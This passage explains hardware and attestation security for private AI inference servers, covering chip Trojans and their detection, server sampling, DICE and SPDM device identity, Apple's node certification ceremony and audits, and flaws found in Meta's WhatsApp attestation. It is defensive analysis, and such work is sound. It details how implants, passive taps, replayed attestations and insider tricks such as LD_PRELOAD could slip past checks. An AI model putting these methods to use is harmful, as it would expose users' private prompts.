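When only 32 bits remain random, an attacker who knows the fixed ones has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities to try, which is easy for a modern computer. If a node created its encryption keys with this generator, an attacker could record the encrypted prompts sent to it and work out the keys later, even though the node's software was genuine and its measurements were correct.

Within a year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that this kind of change is visible after all. They stripped a test chip down to its contact layer, just above the transistors, where an electron microscope could distinguish the different dopants. But imaging this layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a metal layer.

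*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) instead adds an extremely small component. This Trojan contains a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a chosen wire in the processor switches, the capacitor takes a little charge from it. Ordinary programs rarely switch this wire, so the charge leaks away. An attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the Trojan then flips the bit that records whether a program has administrator-level privileges.

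Unlike Becker and colleagues, they had the altered processor manufactured. The attack worked in all 10 chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs did not trigger it. The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. It delayed the wire's signal by about 1.2 picoseconds, compared with a clock period of 4 nanoseconds, and by their estimate used at most half a microwatt. The chip's normal power readings varied by several times that amount, so electrical measurement was unlikely to find it.

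Yang and colleagues also doubted that a microscope would reveal the added gate, because it looks almost identical to the gates around it. This is a good argument if the inspector is just looking for something odd, but it is weaker if the inspector can compare the chip with a trusted layout, since the extra gate sits where the layout has only filler.

### Comparing chips with their design files

Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this kind of comparison in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), using chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one of them made small changes to the design files. The others, who did not know what had been changed or where, stripped the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images and used software to look for differences.

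The team found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The team hoped cleaner conditions and better microscopes would prevent such misses.

A newer analysis of the same images, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better microscopes will not be enough. It compared cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots, and found all 24 swapped cells in the dataset, while the 2023 method had found 21. However, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometer chip, compared with six for the older method.

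Dorschel and colleagues found a more troubling problem with swaps that nobody had tried in 2023. In each of the four generations, some pairs of cells do different things but look the same, or nearly the same. Many of these pairs are logical opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged. On the 28-nanometer chip, five pairs had identical via patterns.

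To show what an attacker could do with such a pair, they altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping just two cells in a 28-nanometer version disabled its privilege check, so every program would run with full control. They did not manufacture this chip, and ordinary use might well expose such a crude change. A Trojan that waited for a trigger would be harder to notice but would need more swaps.

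A chip's designers can prevent these particular swaps by leaving out the look-alike cells. For the 28-nanometer design, this meant excluding nine cell types, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A factory could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. Customers who buy finished chips can't add this protection themselves.

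AI chips have much smaller features than any of these test chips. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, though their evidence is mostly a jump in such cells in a single 28-nanometer library. Analyzing the 28-nanometer chip took about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of human review, on top of the time needed to strip and photograph the chip. X-rays can show similar detail without destroying the chip, but so far only with a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

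All of these checks assume that the design file has not been tampered with. If someone put a Trojan in that file, the manufactured chip will match it. Other researchers therefore search for Trojans in the logic itself. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) does this with graphs that represent a circuit as AND gates and inverters. *COVERT* (2026) addresses off-the-shelf hardware, whose buyers usually lack the design. It tries to activate events inside the processor that might set off a hidden Trojan. A trigger like A2's, which needs a long run of unusual activity, would be hard to set off this way.

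### How many servers to inspect

Since stripping a chip destroys it, inspectors can only do it to a sample. Companies may also be tempted to sample boards to save time. Suppose that 10 servers in a delivery of 1,000 carry implants, and that inspectors choose 100 at random and never overlook an implant. An altered server escapes if it is among the 900 they leave alone. If it does, the next has 899 chances in 999 of escaping too, and so on. The probability that all ten escape is

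(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.35.

A single altered server escapes 90% of the time. The table shows how quickly the odds change as the attacker alters more machines.

| Altered servers out of 1,000 | Chance that all escape if 100 are inspected | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 950 |
| 10 | 35% | 258 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 57 |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 29 |

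Inspectors miss some implants. If they recognized only half of the implants they examined, all ten would escape detection about 60% of the time. The sample also has to be random and secret, because an attacker who knows which servers will be inspected can avoid tampering with them.

Sampling is therefore a good deterrent against a large campaign. If an agency alters a hundred servers, inspectors will almost certainly find at least one and then examine the rest. But an agency that needs only one or two is unlikely to be caught. To protect against a few implants, a provider has to inspect every unit or limit the harm that one altered unit can do.

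A provider can realistically inspect every board, since a photograph takes seconds, but not every chip, so it has to limit the harm that a tampered chip can do. The exception is a Trojan that the factory builds into the masks, the stencils from which it prints every copy of a chip. Every copy then carries the same Trojan, so stripping one chip is enough to find it, provided the inspectors can recognize it. If they can't, spreading requests across servers will not help either, because the other servers' chips carry it too.

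Even a perfect inspection can detect only tampering that has already happened. Someone could still attach a device to the memory bus after installation, so the provider also needs to know who has had access to the server since the inspection.

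## Tracking a server from factory to approval for use

To track who has handled a server, a provider first needs a way to recognize it. Serial numbers are weak evidence, because anyone can print a label, and a part's firmware can report whatever number its author chose. Secret keys inside the parts and signed lists of the parts that belong together are better evidence. Neither will reveal a component that has no key and appears on no list, so providers must also photograph, seal and guard their machines. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-center hardware, warns that cloud companies cannot rely on procurement agreements or attestation alone.

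### Giving each part a key

A part can prove its identity if it holds a secret and can demonstrate this without revealing the secret. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard way to arrange this. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines it for parts that have no separate security chip to rely on. It works like this:

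1. During manufacture, the maker puts a random secret into the part, different for every unit.
2. Each time the part starts, the DICE, a small engine that runs before anything else, hashes the first firmware that is about to run.
3. The DICE combines this hash with the secret to compute an identifier.
4. It blocks access to the secret until the next restart and erases any traces from memory.
5. It starts the firmware and passes it the identifier.

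The formula is

identifier = H(secret ∥ H(firmware)),

where H is again a hash function and ∥ joins two values. A maker can use HMAC(secret, H(firmware)) instead. HMAC is a hash function that takes a key, here the secret, and it protects the secret better than a plain hash does.

The toy hash from the first section multiplies the first value by 7, adds the second and keeps the last three digits. Suppose a network card has the secret 256 and its firmware hashes to 412. The identifier is then 204, because 7 × 256 + 412 = 2204. Firmware that hashes to 413 would give 205, and a card with the secret 611 and the original firmware would give 689. The identifier therefore depends on both the card and its firmware. Under the toy rule, anyone who knew 204 and 412 could calculate the secret. The standard requires a function that makes this infeasible.

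The part can then derive a key pair from the identifier. It keeps the private key inside and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. If malware replaces the firmware, the identifier changes, so the malware cannot sign with the old key.

A legitimate security patch to that firmware also changes the identifier, so someone has to certify the part again. The DICE does not measure itself, so an update to it normally leaves the identifier unchanged. An attacker who could misuse the maker's update process might therefore alter the DICE without affecting the part's identity. The maker may also know the secrets, depending on how it installs them, and a thief who copied them could build parts that pass as genuine.

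### Certificates from the vendor and the operator

At the factory, the vendor signs a certificate for each part's public key, because the key alone does not show who made the part. A buyer who trusts the vendor's root key, which sits at the top of the vendor's chain of certificates, can then recognize all of the vendor's genuine parts.

The vendor has to be sure that it is certifying its own part. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design by Graphcore, a maker of AI chips, that put the root of trust in a separate chip. An encrypted installation process kept that chip's firmware confidential but did not directly protect the firmware's integrity, so someone in the supply chain could have substituted chips that already contained malicious firmware. To counter this, Graphcore put a random value in the genuine bootloader, the first program the chip runs, and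 checked for that value in a signed description of the bootloader.

A large operator can issue its own certificate when the part arrives, using a process described in the Open Compute Project's draft specification on device identity. The operator still has to trust the vendor's certificate, but only on the day it issues its own. If someone steals the vendor's signing key a year later, the thief can certify counterfeit parts, but the operator's systems will reject them because they lack the operator's certificate.

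The operator can also guard against someone who extracted a part's secret before delivery. Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for data-center chips, lets a new owner add random values to the chip, typically by burning them into fuses. One of the chip's keys depends on both the original secret and these values, so a thief who has only the secret can't reproduce that key. This works if the genuine part arrives. If the thief has already replaced it with a copy, the operator may add its random values to the copy and certify the copy.

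In a usual certificate request, the part signs the request with the key that needs a certificate. This proves that someone holds the key, but not that the key is inside a particular device. In the Open Compute Project's draft, the part also signs the request with a key that already has a certificate, and includes a random number from the operator to show that the request is fresh. The draft is unfinished, and its section on confidential computing is still blank.

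### How a server checks its parts

A server contains many small computers, each with its own firmware. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* gives the example of a machine with one root of trust for the main processor and another for a smart network card. A single card can have more than one root of trust. According to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, its BlueField network processor has one for the processor and network hardware and another for the card's management controller.

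Most of these parts cannot talk directly to a customer's phone, so something inside the server has to check them. This is often the server's management controller, and the usual protocol is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). DMTF, an association of technology companies, develops the protocol. Version 1.4 appeared in May 2025 as DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard. A check of a network card has four steps:

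1. The controller and the card agree on a version of the protocol and on cryptographic algorithms.
2. The controller requests the card's certificates and checks that they lead back to a root key it trusts.
3. It sends the card a random number. The card returns a signature that covers the number, which proves that it holds the private key and is not replaying an old reply.
4. It requests measurements of the card's firmware and compares them with values from the maker.

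Nvidia (2025) lists commands for all of these steps among those its devices support. But the SPDM standard requires only the commands for agreeing on versions, capabilities and algorithms, and one for collecting a delayed reply. The commands for certificates, challenges and measurements are optional. OpenPRoT, a project that writes requirements for roots of trust, notes this and makes them compulsory for its own devices. A part can therefore comply with SPDM without being able to prove what it is, and a cloud company that wants the proof has to ask for those commands when it buys the part.

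### Comparing the server with its parts list

SPDM can establish that a network card is genuine, but not that it is the card the factory installed in this server. To check that, the buyer needs a platform certificate, a signed list of the machine's parts that the manufacturer ties to that machine. The Trusted Computing Group's format ties the list to the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own factory-certified key. An attacker cannot simply reuse the list for another machine, because that machine's TPM has a different key.

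Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried out this approach for NIST with laptops, servers and disk drives from five manufacturers. Their guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34), covers creating the list at the factory, checking the machine on arrival, and checking it again while it is in use.

Dell's server illustrates the check on arrival. After building the machine, Dell records its components in a certificate and signs it. When the server arrives, the customer runs an offline program that verifies Dell's signature, then challenges the server's management controller to prove that it holds the matching private key. If either test fails, the program stops because the list of components can't be trusted. If both succeed, it inventories the server and reports every listed part that is missing or different.

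The results were encouraging, although the tests were easy. To simulate a swapped component, the researchers gave Intel's software the parts list for a different machine, and the check failed as it should. It also failed when they supplied the wrong certificate. When they changed the virtual hardware of a virtual machine, the monitoring system detected the change. Nobody tried to disguise a swap, and Diamond and colleagues state that the tests were not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker.

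Some parts could have been disguised, because much of the comparison relied on the manufacturer, model and serial number that each component reported about itself. The Seagate disk drives were an exception, as the software challenged each one to sign a timestamp. Diamond and colleagues expected SPDM to make similar checks possible for other components.

### A swapped card and a hidden tap

Suppose a server leaves the factory with the network card from the toy example, whose secret is 256 and whose identifier is 204. The platform certificate lists the card's model and serial number, and the vendor has certified the public key that the card derives from 204. An intelligence agency intercepts the crate and replaces the card with its own.

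If the agency does nothing else, the serial number doesn't match the list and the server fails the check. A more careful agency would program its card to report the original serial number, and the comparison would pass. It could also copy the original certificate, because certificates are public. But its card has the secret 611, so the identifier is 689 and the private key is different. When the management controller sends a random number, the card can't return a signature that matches the certificate.

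The agency might put the original card back with altered firmware. If that firmware hashes to 413, the identifier becomes 205 and the signature is wrong again. If the agency alters only firmware that runs later, the key may stay the same, but the measurements should reveal the change. To get past all these checks, the agency has to extract the secret from the original card or obtain a false certificate from the vendor.

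Suppose the agency leaves the network card alone and attaches a passive tap to the link between two GPUs, which is unencrypted in Nvidia's H100 generation. The tap copies signals to a small recorder. The tap has no firmware to measure, no certificate and no address the controller could query. The controller finds that every part on the parts list is genuine and has the right firmware, so the server passes.

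A parts list can show that a component is missing or different, but it shows an extra component only if that component reports its presence. The NIST project explicitly excluded any protection that a customer could not verify electronically. Graphcore's design had a related weakness on its development board. An attacker who tampered with the links between chips could obtain keys sent to the AI chip and alter a firmware measurement sent to the root of trust, even if the chips at both ends were genuine.

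Only a physical inspection, or a sign that somebody opened the case, can reveal such a device.

### Apple's route from the factory to a certificate

Apple combines physical and cryptographic checks for its Private Cloud Compute nodes. It photographs and seals each node at the factory and inventories the components. To get the tap from the last example into a node, an agency would have to add it before the photographs were taken and hope nobody recognized it, or get past the seal and the tamper switch afterwards.

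Tom's Hardware reported that Apple was shipping AI servers from a factory in Houston by October 2025. This may shorten the journey to Apple's American data centers, but Apple also rents data center space around the world, so some servers may still travel a long way.

When the nodes arrive, several Apple teams check them again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process, but Apple does not say whether the observer can stop a node from entering service.

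The last stage is a formal procedure that Apple calls a ceremony, which may cover thousands of nodes at once. Apple described it to the accounting firm EY, which audits the process:

1. Members of three separate Apple teams take part. Apple requires all three teams before it issues any certificates.
2. The participants confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit, the software that automates most of the work.
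3. The toolkit puts every node through five validation checks, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate.
4. For the nodes that pass, an offline certificate authority signs the requests. Its keys are in hardware security modules, devices that can sign with a key without releasing it.

During the ceremony, the toolkit also obtains measurements of the software running on each node and compares them with approved values in Apple's public transparency log. Other controls confirm that the security modules have not issued any certificates outside a ceremony. An attacker with one secretly issued certificate could pass off another machine as a checked node.

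The finished certificate covers keys that depend on a secret in the node's Secure Enclave, the security processor inside Apple's chips. This secret serves the same purpose as the one in DICE. Phones reject nodes without a valid certificate, so a machine that skips the ceremony should receive no prompts.

Requiring three teams makes it harder for an agency to get a bad node approved by recruiting staff. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency has a 5% chance of recruiting the person it needs in any one team. If the teams are independent, its chance of recruiting someone in all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. However, if all three teams rely on the same record, the agency can falsify that record instead of recruiting anyone on the teams.

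Apple acknowledges in its description for EY that its certificate authority is only as secure as the information that goes into the process. That is a good reason to compare independent sources, and also to distrust the toolkit, since altered software could show all three teams the same false result. Participants can have the toolkit rerun one check on one node, display the full replies, and list the addresses it queried so that someone can repeat the check by hand.

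The three teams offer much less protection against Apple itself, because their members all work for the company and an order from management or a government could reach all of them. The outside observer is the only participant who is not an Apple employee.

### What the auditors checked

EY has examined the process twice and each time issued a SOC 3 report, which gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. The first report, signed on February 4, 2026, covers July 31, 2024, to July 31, 2025. The second, signed on June 25, 2026, covers May 1, 2025, to April 30, 2026, so the two periods overlap by three months.

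In both reports EY concluded that Apple's controls had been effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality. EY tested the controls as part of its work, so the reports are better evidence than Apple's word alone. They make it less likely that the ceremony is documented but not performed, or that staff routinely skip steps when they are in a hurry.

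The reports cover only the system for approving nodes, and EY gives no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or on the performance or integrity of its AI services. They describe Apple's own hardware and do not cover Apple's servers at Google, which have a separate hardware ledger, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. The later opinion does not cover nodes that Apple approved after April 30, 2026.

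A more serious exclusion concerns the buildings. Besides its own data centers, Apple uses space at three colocation companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which rent out room for other companies' servers and provide the physical security. EY did not test their security. Apple reviews audit reports on these companies once a year and lists the measures it expects of them:

- An authorized person approves physical access, and appropriate staff review it every quarter.
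- The company revokes access within 24 hours of deactivating an employee's or vendor's record.
- Cameras record the entrances to server areas, and the company keeps the images for 90 days.

These are ordinary data-center rules, and a state-level attacker could plan around them. A dismissed technician might still have a working badge for most of a day. If someone finds a tap four months after it was installed, the recording of the person who carried it in may no longer exist.

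Both reports list limits that no set of controls can remove, including design flaws in components, failures at a vendor or business partner, and "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means". The last fits the state-level attacker in Apple's threat model. The wording is identical in the two reports and is probably standard caution rather than a finding about Apple. Even so, these audits are not evidence that the process would stop an intelligence agency.

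An audit of controls can show that staff compared every node with its factory record, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that comparison would expose a well-made implant. To measure that, someone would have to put altered nodes into the process without telling the inspectors and count how many they caught, much as the researchers in Bochum did with altered chip designs. Neither report describes such a test.

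Ordinary users also cannot hold EY responsible for its opinion. The reports are for Apple, its business customers and members of its security research program. Anyone else must agree not to rely on the reports before reading them.

### Repairs and replacement parts

Shipping is fairly easy to check because nothing about the server is supposed to change. Repairs are harder to check because a technician has to break the seal, open the case and install a part that is not on the original list, and each of these would be a sign of tampering at any other time.

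Suppose a provider runs 10,000 servers and has to open 3% of them each year. Authorized workers with tools and spare parts would then open 300 servers a year, nearly one a day. An agency that recruits one of these workers does not have to defeat the tamper switch, because the alarm is expected. In the NIST project, removing the cover of an HP laptop disabled the machine until an administrator unlocked it, which a dishonest administrator could do as easily as an honest one.

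After the repair, someone has to update the parts list, or the server will fail every later check. Diamond and colleagues describe several ways to do this, each of which requires trusting different people. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Who records the new part | Who signs the new record | Who could add a bad part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta certificate, which lists changes to the original | The owner's administrator | Usually the owner | An insider with access to the owner's signing key |
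| Intel's online service | The owner's administrator | Intel | An administrator who submits a false list |
| Dell's repair process | Dell's technician | Dell | A technician who installs an altered part |

A delta certificate refers back to the manufacturer's original, so anyone checking the server can follow the whole chain of changes. This is useful in an investigation, but it does not show that each change was honest. The company that runs the servers also signs the delta certificate, and in a private inference system that is the party users are most worried about. In Dell's process, Dell signs instead of the operator, but its signing system still depends on a report from a technician at the machine. None of the three methods would record a passive tap fitted during the repair.

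The certificate for an individual part, such as a card, may be for a key that depends on the part's firmware. When the firmware changes, the key changes too and the certificate stops working. The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and warns that restoring the earlier firmware makes the old key and certificate work again. A card could therefore leave the building for repair, run other firmware while it is away, and return with its original firmware and a valid certificate. To prevent this, the operator has to permanently revoke the card's certificate when the card leaves, for example by adding the certificate to a revocation list. The draft does not cover revocation.

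Spare parts need their own recorded history, because they may sit in a warehouse for months and technicians often need them urgently. Diamond and colleagues describe a fictional company that rushes to replace its servers on nights and weekends, with help from the reseller's technicians. The new machines run 25% slower than the old ones and contact unfamiliar addresses abroad. Investigators find counterfeit components and malware, and more counterfeits in the reseller's stock. A competent agency's implant would not slow the server down, so a company could not rely on slow performance to detect it.

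After a failed node is removed, the larger danger is that an altered node or part goes back into service with the original's approval. The removal is less of a risk to users' past prompts. Apple's nodes use new random encryption keys for their data storage after every restart, so a thief who took the drive from a dead node should find nothing readable.

The safest policy is to treat every repaired server as a new one. The provider would revoke the old certificate before the repair, then inspect and photograph the inside again, seal the case and put the server through a full ceremony. The server earns no revenue until this is done. A provider with thousands of interchangeable nodes can reduce the cost by leaving failed ones switched off until there are enough for a batch, or by retiring them. Apple's requirements call for a chain of custody over the node's "entire lifecycle", which should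 include repairs.

Even with a perfect chain of custody, a certificate from the ceremony shows only that the node passed its checks on a particular day. The phone must still check what software the node is running just before sending a prompt.

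## Checking a server before sending it a prompt

A phone can't inspect a server, so it has to decide whether to send a prompt using evidence that arrives over the network. That evidence is an attestation, and checking it takes five steps:

1. The phone sends the server a random number, called a nonce, and the server returns an attestation that covers it.
2. The phone verifies the certificates that link the chip's signing key to a manufacturer or provider it already trusts.
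3. It compares the measurements in the attestation with approved ones.
4. It confirms that the encryption key the server offers belongs to the attested machine.
5. It encrypts the prompt to that key.

Meta's system for WhatsApp follows these steps closely. Hess, Hussain and colleagues audited the system for Trail of Bits before its launch and found flaws at almost every step (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, 2025).

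### What an attacker gains at each step

When a phone connects, software inside Meta's confidential VM generates a new key pair. It then has the AMD chip's security processor sign a report containing the VM's measurements, a hash of the new public key, and a hash of a bundle that includes the phone's nonce.

Without a nonce, an attacker can replay an old attestation. WhatsApp did not originally use one, and Hess and colleagues describe how engineers at Meta could have exploited this. The engineers would buy an ordinary AMD server processor, run Meta's genuine software on it, and attack its memory until they obtained the private key for an attestation. They could then put a fake server in Meta's network and keep reading prompts without attacking the chip again. WhatsApp now requires a nonce, so an attestation from one connection cannot be reused for another.

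The phone next checks the certificates for the key that signed the report. AMD certifies each chip's signing key through a chain of certificates that ends at a root key built into WhatsApp. Without this check, anyone could invent a report and sign it with their own key. But a valid chain shows only that an AMD chip signed the report. The phone also needs to establish whether the chip's firmware is up to date and whether the chip belongs to Meta.

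WhatsApp used to read the firmware version only from the report, where compromised old firmware could falsify it. AMD's certificate for the chip's key also contains the version, and the firmware cannot change the certificate. WhatsApp now checks that the two versions match.

It was harder to establish who owned the chip. Researchers had published signing keys extracted from AMD chips, and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. An insider could have used one of these keys to pass off any machine as a genuine server. Meta now records each server's identity at enrollment and publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in an outside log. Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because it doesn't establish where a chip came from or whether someone had tampered with it before enrollment. Apple's certificate ceremony addresses this more directly, because Apple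 certifies a node's key only after checking the node.

A genuine chip can still run malicious software, so the phone has to compare the measurements with approved values. In the toy example from the first section, it would accept a final value of 327 and reject 376. WhatsApp accepts measurements signed by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that keeps a log of Meta's releases, so it doesn't store the whole list of approved values.

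This check was too permissive in two ways. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs, and WhatsApp did not check which log a measurement came from. An engineer could have entered malicious software in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. Entries also never expired, so phones would have kept accepting a release with a publicly known flaw.

Phones now accept entries only from trusted logs, and approval of the VM's software expires after three weeks. Meta can also revoke a release early. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, but each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so a malicious server might be able to keep showing phones an old list for up to a day.

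The phone also hashes the public encryption key it received and compares the result with the hash in the signed report. Without this check, an attacker between the phone and the server could pass on the genuine attestation but replace the server's key with their own. The phone's other checks would still pass, and the attacker could read the prompt.

NCC Group found a weakness at this step in Google's open-source library for attested connections. The function that checks whether the attestation and the connection belong together would report success even if no attestation had passed. NCC Group called the function "a bit fragile" but did not count this as a vulnerability, because other code should prevent the situation.

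Finally, the phone encrypts the prompt. Each WhatsApp connection uses temporary keys, so stealing a server's key later does not unlock earlier prompts. However, a large quantum computer could break the encryption that Hess and colleagues reviewed, so a state-level attacker could record encrypted prompts and decrypt them once such a machine exists. Meta replied that it was working on stronger algorithms and that its anonymous routing made the attack unlikely. Anonymous routing offers little protection against an agency that taps the user's own internet connection, because the agency already knows whose traffic it is recording.

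### What the measurements missed

A matching measurement is of little use if the software then loads something that nobody measured. When Meta's VM started, it read settings from a disk supplied by the host, the machine it ran on. One file on the disk set environment variables, named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code. An insider who controlled the host could have pointed LD_PRELOAD at a malicious file disguised as a log proof. The code would have run with full privileges inside the protected VM, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters in their values.

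The host also supplied tables describing the VM's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that run during startup. Hess and colleagues created a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into a VM's memory without changing the measurement. Meta switched to a bootloader that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the measurement.

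In another case, the VM compared its model files and prompts with their log entries, but if they did not match, it printed an error and started the service anyway. Meta fixed this too. Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the flaws if it had tested what happens when components misbehave.

Meta chose not to fix a flaw in how it hashes folders of model files and prompts. The hash covers the files' contents and order, but not their names. If a folder contained one prompt for summarizing long conversations and another for short ones, an insider could rename the files so that the VM used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations. The hash would stay the same as long as the files stayed in the same alphabetical order. Meta says these files contain no code, and it has stopped using a file format that could run code while loading. That removes the worst danger, but an insider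 might still be able to make the model follow the wrong instructions.

In April and May 2025, Hess and colleagues reviewed what Meta had done about their 28 findings.

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Meta only partly fixed two high-severity flaws. The proof that a chip belongs to Meta is weak, and its software is hard to match to source code.

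Six consultants spent a total of 12 person-weeks on the audit. They attempted no physical attacks and did not review Cloudflare's log software or the firmware from AMD and Nvidia. NCC Group audited the same system separately. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports that it produced 21 findings. The audits clearly made the system safer, but a few weeks of work uncovered eight severe flaws, so others probably remain. Meta has also changed the software many times since.

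### Extending the check to the GPU

The phone checks an AMD processor, but the model runs mainly on Nvidia GPUs. If the phone only collected a report from each chip, it could accept genuine reports from two different machines. The processor might then send the prompt to a different, unprotected GPU. To prevent this, the processor has to check the GPU it is connected to.

In Meta's system, this happens while the VM is starting:

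1. The VM obtains a signed report from the GPU, validates it, and compares the GPU's measurements with values that Nvidia publishes.
2. If anything doesn't match, the VM shuts down.
3. If everything matches, Nvidia's driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, based on the SPDM protocol from the previous section.

The AMD chip's measurement covers the software that performs these steps, so if a phone accepts the measurement, the VM should reject an unverified GPU. The channel's keys must also belong to the GPU that signed the report, for the same reason that the phone checks the server's key.

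Hess and colleagues found that Meta's VMs originally switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested a report from the GPU. An insider could have plugged in a device that imitated a GPU in that mode, recorded the data, and passed the work to a real GPU with its protection turned off. Meta added the missing check but had not yet added a check for revoked credentials by the final fix review.

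A WhatsApp prompt also passes through several servers. The phone checks the orchestrator, and the orchestrator checks the servers that hold the models. An orchestrator with outdated rules might accept a model server that the phone would have rejected, so the phone sends its own requirements with each request, including the current time and minimum firmware versions. The orchestrator combines them with its own rules and applies whichever are stricter. It needs the phone's time because a malicious host could otherwise set the clock back and make expired software look current.

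Users who turn on reporting in WhatsApp can later export attestation details for all the protected servers that processed their data. This lets a researcher check the model servers too, but only after the prompt has reached them.

### What a transparency log proves

An approved list is only as trustworthy as whoever controls it. If a provider could add the measurement of malicious software for one afternoon, run that software, and then delete the entry, phones would accept it and nobody could find out afterwards. A transparency log makes the deletion detectable.

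Many logs use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single value, the root, covers every entry. Suppose a log uses the toy hash from the earlier examples and contains four releases, with measurements of 412, 87, 530 and 246.

- The first pair gives 7 × 412 + 87 = 2971, or 971.
- The second pair gives 7 × 530 + 246 = 3956, or 956.
- Combining the two gives 7 × 971 + 956 = 7753, so the root is 753.

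The log's keeper can prove that 530 is in the log by supplying only 246 and 971. The phone uses them to calculate 956 and then 753, and compares 753 with the root the keeper signed. Even with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 values. If someone later changed 530 to 531, the root would become 760, and anyone who had saved the old root would notice.

A dishonest keeper could still maintain two logs and show one to phones and the other to researchers. Each log would look consistent by itself, so the only way to catch this is to compare the roots that different people received.

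Meta's log is simpler. Cloudflare numbers, timestamps and signs each entry but does not link it to earlier ones. Hess and colleagues point out that Cloudflare could therefore change an old entry for anyone who starts reading the log later. To notice, that person would have to compare every entry with an earlier reader's copy. They suggested including a hash of the log's previous state in each new entry, so that two people who agreed on the latest entry would agree on the whole history.

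Meta replied that cheating would take two companies working together, and its October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log. Involving two companies protects well against a dishonest employee at either one, but less well against a government, since both companies are American and the same authorities could order both to cooperate.

### Why someone has to examine the software

A log entry is only a hash, which commits the provider to a particular release but doesn't show that the release is safe. Hess and colleagues give the example of an engineer who alters the VM's bootloader so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a hash, instead of all 32, before loading the next piece of software. The altered bootloader behaves normally in every test, so Meta approves it and the log records it like any other release.

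The engineer then tries variations of a malicious file until the first 4 bytes of its hash match. This takes about 4.3 billion attempts, which a computer can easily make. Phones accept the server because the bootloader's measurement is in the log. To find the problem, someone has to reverse-engineer the bootloader and notice that it compares only the first 4 bytes.

How hard it is to check a server depends on what the provider publishes. A binary is the machine code that the server runs, and source code is the readable text that programmers write. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary. Many builds are not reproducible, often because the tools add details such as the time of compilation to the binary.

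| What the provider publishes | What outsiders can do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a hash | See that a release exists | The release could do anything |
| The binary | Match it to the hash and analyze the machine code | A tiny backdoor could be very hard to find |
| The source code | Read how the software should work | The server could be running something else |
| The source code, with a reproducible build | Rebuild the binary and match it to the hash | Reviewers could overlook a flaw, or the build tools could add one |

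Before the audit, someone at Meta compiled the bootloader by hand, and the build process fetched it from internal storage. Even Meta's reviewers might not have noticed an altered version. Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks where each component came from, which makes it much harder for a single engineer to tamper with the software unnoticed. But when the audit ended, outsiders still could not rebuild the complete software. Meta commits to releasing binaries to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts private.

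Apple committed in its 2024 design post to publishing the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant software updates are available, if that is sooner. It also publishes source code for some security-critical components. Apple's 2026 announcement said that verifiable transparency remains a core requirement for its servers at Google.

During those 90 days, phones can send prompts to software that no outside researcher has been able to examine. If an insider puts a backdoor in a release on the day Apple logs it, phones accept the release immediately, while researchers see only a hash until Apple publishes the image. Someone may then find the backdoor, and Apple cannot deny having logged the release, but the nodes may already have leaked three months of prompts.

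The delay matters more for releases that go out of use quickly. Meta may hold back software that contains confidential security fixes, typically for up to 90 days, to avoid revealing a flaw before other companies have patched it. But its VM software expires after three weeks, so a malicious release could be out of use for 69 days before anyone outside Meta could examine it.

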